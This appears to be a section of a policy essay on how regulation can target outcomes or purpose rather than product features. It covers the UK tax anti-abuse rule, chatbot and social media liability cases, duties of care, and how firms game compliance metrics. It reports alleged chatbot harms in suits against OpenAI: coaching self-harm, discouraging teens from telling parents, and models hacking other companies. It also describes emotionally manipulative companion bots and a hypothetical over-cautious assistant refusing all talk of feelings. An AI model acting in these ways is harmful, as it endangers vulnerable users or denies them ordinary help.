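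Since July 15, 2026, lenders that finance customers' purchases from other businesses have needed authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority, however few payments they ask for. They must check that customers can afford to repay, and customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A shop or gym that gives its own customers interest-free credit remains exempt. A lender might try to use this exemption by buying a coat from a store and immediately reselling it to the customer on credit. The Treasury anticipated this, and the legislation covers such resales.

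## Rules that target outcomes or purpose instead of features

The British Treasury kept lenders from using resales to avoid the buy now, pay later rules by anticipating the tactic and naming it in the legislation. Tax authorities can't name every scheme in advance, so many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials cancel the benefit of a scheme even if it complies with every specific provision. Other laws have no list of features and instead hold a company responsible for the harm its product does, for what it told customers about the risk, or for failing to look for the risk and reduce it.

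### How a general anti-avoidance rule works

In 1929 a Scottish judge, Lord Clyde, wrote that nobody has to arrange his affairs so that the tax authority can "put the largest possible shovel into his stores". Parliament rejected that approach in 2013 by enacting a general anti-abuse rule, according to HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020). HMRC, the UK tax authority, applies the rule in four steps:

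1. Officials ask whether, viewed objectively, a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Much ordinary planning meets this condition.
2. They ask whether the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".
3. They notify the taxpayer, who has 45 days to reply, and then ask an independent panel for its opinion. The taxpayer has another 21 days to comment to the panel.
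4. If they still consider the arrangement abusive, they adjust the tax to a just and reasonable amount, which isn't necessarily the highest one.

Under the second step, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if other people could reasonably defend it. One sign of abuse is a tax result that differs from the economic result, unless Parliament anticipated it. The rule covers an investor who uses contrived contracts to claim a tax relief without taking an equivalent economic risk, but not a trader who forms a company and takes her profits as dividends. In court, HMRC must prove the abuse and the judge must take the panel's opinion into account, according to the explanatory notes to the *Finance Act 2013* (2013).

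General anti-avoidance rules appear to reduce tax avoidance. *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) found that avoidance fell significantly among companies in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. The UK put that burden on HMRC, so its rule may deter less. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) also found a reduction among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its rule in January 2008. But China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% on the same day, which by itself made avoidance less rewarding.

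The uncertainty these rules create is harder to measure. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016) calls the line between acceptable and unacceptable arrangements a matter of degree and warns against impeding ordinary business. Shortly before the British rule took effect, the law firm Macfarlanes argued in *The GAAR an anti-avoidance rule in all but name* that the guidance failed to remove the uncertainty, because HMRC treated all avoidance as inherently unreasonable. Multinational companies can also respond by investing in another country, though *Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* describes the evidence on this as limited.

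A general rule also needs a penalty to deter avoidance. In the exit-cost example, the legal duties cost the designer 10 and leaving the definition costs 1. If officials defeat the attempt with probability p and only reimpose the duties, the designer expects to pay 1 + 10p by leaving and 10 by complying, so leaving costs less if p is below 90%. In 2016 the UK added a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage that HMRC cancels. With an equivalent penalty, the designer would expect to pay 1 + 16p by leaving, which is less than 10 only if p is below about 56%.

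### What an equivalent for AI products would need to say

Most of the anti-avoidance rules in AI laws are narrow. New York's Article 48 deals with corporate structure, and the EU AI Act punishes deliberate misclassification under one article. A general rule might treat a product as covered, despite a missing feature, if it met three conditions:

- avoiding coverage was a main purpose of leaving the feature out
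- the product exposes people to substantially the same harm as a covered product
- the legislature did not intend to leave such products alone.

The third condition matters because some legislatures want companies to drop features. Florida, for example, told the courts that platforms could avoid HB 3 by doing so, which would make it hard for the state to call the change abusive later.

This rule would probably have covered Nvidia's A800. Nvidia built the chip to stay below a published limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later found that such chips were nearly as good for training as restricted ones. The rule would not cover a powerful AI model that falls below a compute threshold only because its developers trained it efficiently.

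The rule also applies only if all its conditions are met, and purpose may be the easiest one to avoid. A company that replaces its companion chatbot's emotional questions with statements could first survey users and record that they prefer statements. British officials judge purpose objectively for this reason, so such a record doesn't settle the matter. They would ask whether the change makes commercial sense apart from the tax.

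Product regulators would have more trouble than tax officials with the second condition. HMRC can calculate what a taxpayer would have owed without the scheme. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot making leading statements causes about as much attachment as one asking questions. No study has yet tested this directly. If the company had never sold a version that asked questions, the regulator would also have no earlier product to compare it with.

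Late enforcement is also a bigger problem for AI products than for taxes. HMRC can collect unpaid tax years later with interest, but a crisis referral that comes two years late doesn't help the teenager who needed it. A regulator could avoid unfair surprise by warning a company before imposing penalties, as the British procedure warns taxpayers, but the company could then sell the redesigned product without penalty until the warning arrived.

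### Product liability and the Character.AI case

Under product liability law, a person injured by a product can sue its maker over a defective design, whether or not the product meets a legal definition of a companion chatbot. American courts use two main tests of defectiveness. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost.

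Suppose a companion app could add a system that detects talk of suicide and brings in a crisis service. The system would cost $3 million a year, including the value of lost use, and prevent harm that a court would value at $8 million. Under the second test, the app without it is probably defective. If the company rewrites all the app's emotional questions as statements, the preventable harm might fall to $7.5 million. That is still more than the system would cost, so the app would probably still be defective. The same rewrite could, however, end all the company's duties under New York's Article 47.

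Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was the first major test of this approach for chatbots. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the app lacked proper age checks and presented its characters as real people. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in conversations. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she was not prepared to rule at that stage that the output was speech.

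*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026. Families in New York, Texas and Colorado had brought similar suits. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Where a rule distinguishes design from ideas, companies can instead dispute which of the two a chatbot's behavior belongs to. An age check is plainly part of the design. But when a chatbot tells a boy that it loves him, the company can call the remark expression, while the family can call it a product of how the company trained the model, and both descriptions are accurate. If the company added a good age check but kept every such remark, it would remove the clearest design claim, though children who passed the check could still become attached to the chatbot.

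Damages also deter only companies that can pay them. Character.AI was in bankruptcy by October 2026, and a small operator with few assets has less to fear from a large verdict than Google does.

### The 2026 social media trials

Juries have applied similar reasoning to social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features of Instagram and YouTube, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. The plaintiffs won $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026). Florida's HB 3 names the same two features but covers a platform only if it also meets other conditions, such as heavy use by children. The jury, however, could consider how the whole product affected a particular person.

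The sum is trivial for either company, but it matters as a signal because plaintiffs have filed thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a judge added $567 million in relief in August.

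A much larger case against Meta, brought by dozens of states, went to trial in federal court on August 18. Meta had tried to stop it with an appeal based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Meta settled in the second week of the trial.

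The settlement is largely a list of features. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will by default have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must hide like and reaction counts from them, ban cosmetic-surgery filters, block notifications during school hours and at night, and offer a non-personalized feed. An independent auditor will check compliance.

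The states sued over harm and deception, but the settlement regulates features because a court order has to tell a company what to do. Some of those features have obvious substitutes. A ban on showing the number of likes, for example, may not stop Meta from showing a teenager how many people watched her video. Meta would still have to follow the other rules, since each applies separately. The daily limit is closer to a rule about outcomes because it restricts the time a teenager spends, however Meta designs the feed.

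The restrictions bind only Meta, so a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok. To address this, the settlement ties Meta's payment to whether its competitors accept similar restrictions. Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta will pay less than $13 billion over ten years, but more than $17 billion if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and make payments of their own. Those restrictions on its competitors would reduce Meta's disadvantage. Meta's obligations expire after ten years.

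### Consumer-protection suits against OpenAI

The New Mexico verdict became a model for suits against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had concealed serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

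The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states also object to OpenAI models that hacked into other companies. They argue that OpenAI could foresee these harms and misled the public about how well it tested the product.

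OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Most or all of the alleged incidents may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

A claim that OpenAI misled people about safety does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a companion. OpenAI might escape New York's Article 47 by describing ChatGPT as a work tool, but that description is no defense to such a claim. The description might even help the states if they could show that OpenAI knew many people used ChatGPT for emotional support.

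But a company can also reduce its risk under deception law by changing what it tells customers, without changing the chatbot. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* suggests that the cases may depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product. A company could delete "safe for teens" from its website and add a warning that the chatbot may give harmful advice, though a lonely 15-year-old is unlikely to read the warning.

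Many consumer-protection laws also forbid unfair practices, and a warning doesn't necessarily make an unfair practice lawful. Under the federal version, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A state relying on a similar provision would need evidence about the harm itself. It would then have to answer the defenses that OpenAI is likely to copy from Meta: the output is protected speech, the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app, and the company has since added safeguards.

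The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This rule would be almost entirely outcome-based. It would be hard to design around, but a judge would have to decide what counts as alignment and how a company could prove it.

### Duties of care

Unlike an injury lawsuit, a duty of care can apply before anyone is harmed, because it requires a company to assess how its product might hurt people and take reasonable steps to prevent that.

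The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risks that illegal content poses to users, and the risks to children if children are likely to use the service. Services must consider how their design and operation affect those risks, and reduce them proportionately. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These duties would still apply if a platform replaced autoplay with a video that starts when the user stops scrolling.

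But the Act's scope depends on features. As enacted, it mainly covered search services and "user-to-user" services, where one person can encounter what another has posted. Ofcom explained that the Act did not cover a chatbot if people could interact only with the chatbot, it did not search several websites or databases, and it could not generate pornography. A company offering companion chatbots could therefore avoid the Act by writing all the characters itself and not letting users share their own. It would lose a large library of characters but keep the private conversations in which people become attached. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to the chatbots the Act did not cover.

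The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess "systemic risks", including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and reduce them effectively. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached this duty. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized feed, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night. It also said that users could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. TikTok rejected the findings as false.

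The Commission's list resembles Florida's, but TikTok can't end the case by removing only the feature that is easiest to give up. If TikTok removed autoplay and minors still scrolled through the night, the Commission could find that it had not reduced the risk effectively. However, the Commission took two years from opening its investigation to reach even the preliminary finding, while a Florida official could check for autoplay in a minute.

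A regulator can add an anti-avoidance rule to an individual settlement, as an earlier TikTok case shows. TikTok Lite gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards program from the EU and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. Such a promise is easier to interpret than a general rule because it refers to a specific, known program.

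In the United States, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025. A House version introduced that December left out the duty of care and instead required platforms to have reasonable policies against a narrower set of harms. The bill does not appear to have become law.

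### Proof, forecasts and fair notice

An outcome-based rule requires somebody to show that the product caused the harm, which can be very difficult even when it did. Suppose 1,100 of a million teenage users seriously injure themselves in a year, and 1,000 would have done so without the product. The product caused 100 of these injuries, so the chance that it caused any given one is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Civil courts normally require a plaintiff to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the only evidence is the difference in rates, all 1,100 lose. The product would have to more than double the risk for any of them to win on that evidence alone.

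Individual evidence can solve this problem, and chatbots produce more of it than feeds do. A jury can learn far more from a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide plan than from a record showing that a girl watched 300 videos. Some courts also accept proof that a product was a substantial factor in an injury, even if it wasn't the only cause. States that seek civil penalties usually don't have to link each penalty to a particular injury. Outcome-based rules are therefore more practical in some cases, but many people with a weak transcript and a long history of depression would still lose.

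Harm may not simply increase with use, either. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it. A rule that made platforms liable for every hour of use would penalize some harmless use.

A duty to forecast harm applies before anyone is injured, but the company writes the first forecast. It has better data than anyone else and a reason to interpret it favorably. It may also have no good basis for forecasting the effects of a new product. Before companion chatbots became popular, a careful developer might have predicted rude or false answers but not emotional dependency.

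Companies also can't know exactly what a duty of reasonable care allows. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee on how legal uncertainty can lead people to take wasteful precautions, especially when penalties are large. A company that isn't sure what a court will require can reduce its chance of liability by being more cautious than the law demands. An AI developer might make its homework assistant refuse any conversation about feelings, just as it might under the GUARD Act.

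American courts have been especially skeptical of duties to protect children from harmful content. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required businesses to assess before launch whether a service that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking that requirement. It reasoned that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about what harms children and act as censors for the state. A trial judge blocked the whole Act in March 2025, and litigation over its other provisions continued.

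That decision is a serious problem for outcome-based rules in the United States, because assessing harm well often requires looking at content. If the risk assessments in SB 1119, California's new chatbot law, face a similar challenge, their survival may depend partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, a question that Conway left open. Florida's HB 3, by contrast, survived partly because it applies based on a list of features, regardless of content. Drafters may therefore have to choose between listing features, which companies can avoid, and imposing duties based on outcomes, which courts may block.

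Settlements can sometimes get around this, since a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature could not lawfully impose. Calvert notes that critics of the Meta settlement object to some of its terms for this reason. He also reports the criticism that it amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that the process came to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. No legislature voted on the two-hour limit, and neither did teenagers or rival platforms.

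### The case for testable features

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the opposite argument in testimony to Washington State legislators in February 2026. The state's bill on companion chatbots restricted "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". The foundation argued that these undefined terms would lead to disputes over tone, context and intent, with inconsistent results, and that operators would restrict harmless conversations as a precaution. It preferred duties that an official can check, such as disclosing that the chatbot isn't human and keeping a protocol for talk of suicide.

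It also objected to giving operators heavier duties once they know a user is a minor, without telling them how to find out. Some operators would collect more personal information than they need, and others would block all users from lawful services.

Its strongest point is about fair notice, since two officials who read the same transcript might disagree about whether praise is excessive. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expressed a similar concern about New York's ban on chatbot features, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

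One reply is that designers can easily stay just outside a line that officials can easily check. This is a good objection to using testable features to decide which products a law covers, but a weaker one to the duties that the Reason Foundation wants. If a law requires every chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, a company that drops the disclosure is still covered by the law and has broken it.

A better reply is that these duties do not cover most of the chatbot's relationship with the user. The testimony proposes an affirmative defense, a set of facts that an accused company can prove to avoid liability. With some exceptions, an operator could use it by taking reasonable steps to disclose that the service is AI, to stop it from claiming to be human, and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. An operator could meet all three conditions while its chatbot still tells a 14-year-old every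 night that it will be lonely without her. Operators would give up almost nothing to qualify, so this defense could become the easiest way to avoid liability under the law.

Vague terms can also be made measurable. A regulator could publish a procedure like the one De Freitas and colleagues used to classify chatbots' farewells, have trained raters apply it to a random sample of conversations, and act only if the raters agreed closely and found the behavior in more than, for example, 5% of farewells. The operator could run the same test before release to estimate whether its product would comply, but it would need real or realistic conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

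### How companies can game outcome measures

A company can also meet a percentage like that without serving its purpose. The Meta settlement requires the company to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If Meta receives 1,000 reports, it can take longer than six hours to answer 100 of them and still comply. The reports that take longest to investigate, such as an allegation that an adult is grooming a child, are the most likely to wait. Meta could also improve its figure by sending instant automated replies, if those count as responses, or by making the reporting button harder to find. The independent auditor can look for such tactics but would need more than the percentage to detect them.

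A company has more freedom if it may choose its own metric. A chatbot operator could report that conversations became 20% shorter without mentioning that users now open the app twice as often, which raises total time by 60% (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). It could also report average well-being, which can improve while a small group gets much worse. Such an average could hide the users who showed signs of dependency in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

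The other way to avoid these rules is to produce less evidence of harm. Internal research helps a company find and fix problems, but a plaintiff can use the same research to prove that the company knew about them. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted or suppressed research on how its virtual reality products affected children. Meta denied the allegation. Whether or not it is true, companies have an incentive not to measure harm, because they could have to hand over alarming results.

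Legislators can weaken that incentive by requiring certain measurements and giving outside researchers access to data. The Digital Services Act does both to some extent. It requires risk assessments and yearly audits, and it lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms. A court can also treat missing research as a failure of care, but it would first have to decide what a reasonable company would have studied.

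### Combining features with outcomes

Companies that design products to avoid a feature-based definition are still subject to other laws. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* points out that specific technology rules add to federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices and to the common law of fraud. Drafters can combine specific and general rules more deliberately.

The simplest combination is a broad definition with light duties. A law could require every system that holds open-ended conversations to disclose that it is an AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The Reason Foundation considers these duties concrete. Because complying would cost little, the law wouldn't need many exemptions, and a companion company could avoid it only by removing open-ended conversation from its product. Heavier duties, such as limits on emotional pressure, would apply only where an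 assessment or an investigation found a serious risk.

A law with a broad definition can also impose a heavier duty if that duty restricts the harm directly. The 2015 military lending rule does this by setting a 36% cap on the price of nearly all the consumer credit it covers, so a lender that already charges less has little to change. Emotional dependence has no equally simple measure that a rule could cap.

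A second combination uses the feature list to set a presumption. If a chatbot has any listed feature, such as memory or declarations of affection, the law presumes that the heavier duties apply unless the operator proves that the product is low-risk. If the chatbot has none of them, the regulator can still impose the duties by proving that the risk is high. The EU AI Act uses its compute threshold in roughly this way.

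Suppose the heavier duties cost an operator 10, and a chatbot with a listed feature has a 90% chance of being subject to them. The operator's expected cost is 9. If it spends 1 to remove the feature, the presumption no longer applies and the regulator has to prove the risk. If the regulator would succeed 40% of the time, the operator's expected cost falls to 1 + 4 = 5. Removing the feature saves the operator money unless the regulator's chance of success is at least 80%. A presumption therefore works well if the regulator has the data and staff to win most cases without it. If the regulator is weak, companies would still drop the listed feature that is cheapest to remove.

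| Role of the list | What happens if a designer drops one listed feature |
|---|---|
| conjunctive limit on scope | all the duties end |
| list of bans | the bans on the other features remain |
| presumption, any one feature | nothing, unless it was the last one; then the regulator must prove the risk |

A third combination lists safety measures instead of risky features and gives companies that adopt them a safe harbor. The Online Safety Act treats a service as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that Ofcom's codes of practice recommend for that duty. A company may comply in another way, but it must then justify its choice. The safe harbor addresses much of the complaint about fair notice, because a small company can read the code and follow it.

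A safe harbor can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. If Ofcom's code leaves out a risk that a platform has found in its own assessment, the platform may be able to comply by following the code without addressing that risk. Ofcom can amend the code, as New York's attorney general can add to the list of banned chatbot features, but only after it learns of the problem and consults on a solution.

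A law could narrow this protection by letting a company rely on a listed measure only against the risk that the measure addresses, and only until the company's own data show that the measure isn't working. Under that version of the Reason Foundation's defense, an operator with a sound crisis protocol would be protected if its chatbot mishandled one conversation about suicide, but not against a claim that the chatbot used guilt to keep a child from logging off. The law would also have to require operators to collect the data, because otherwise they could keep their protection by not checking.
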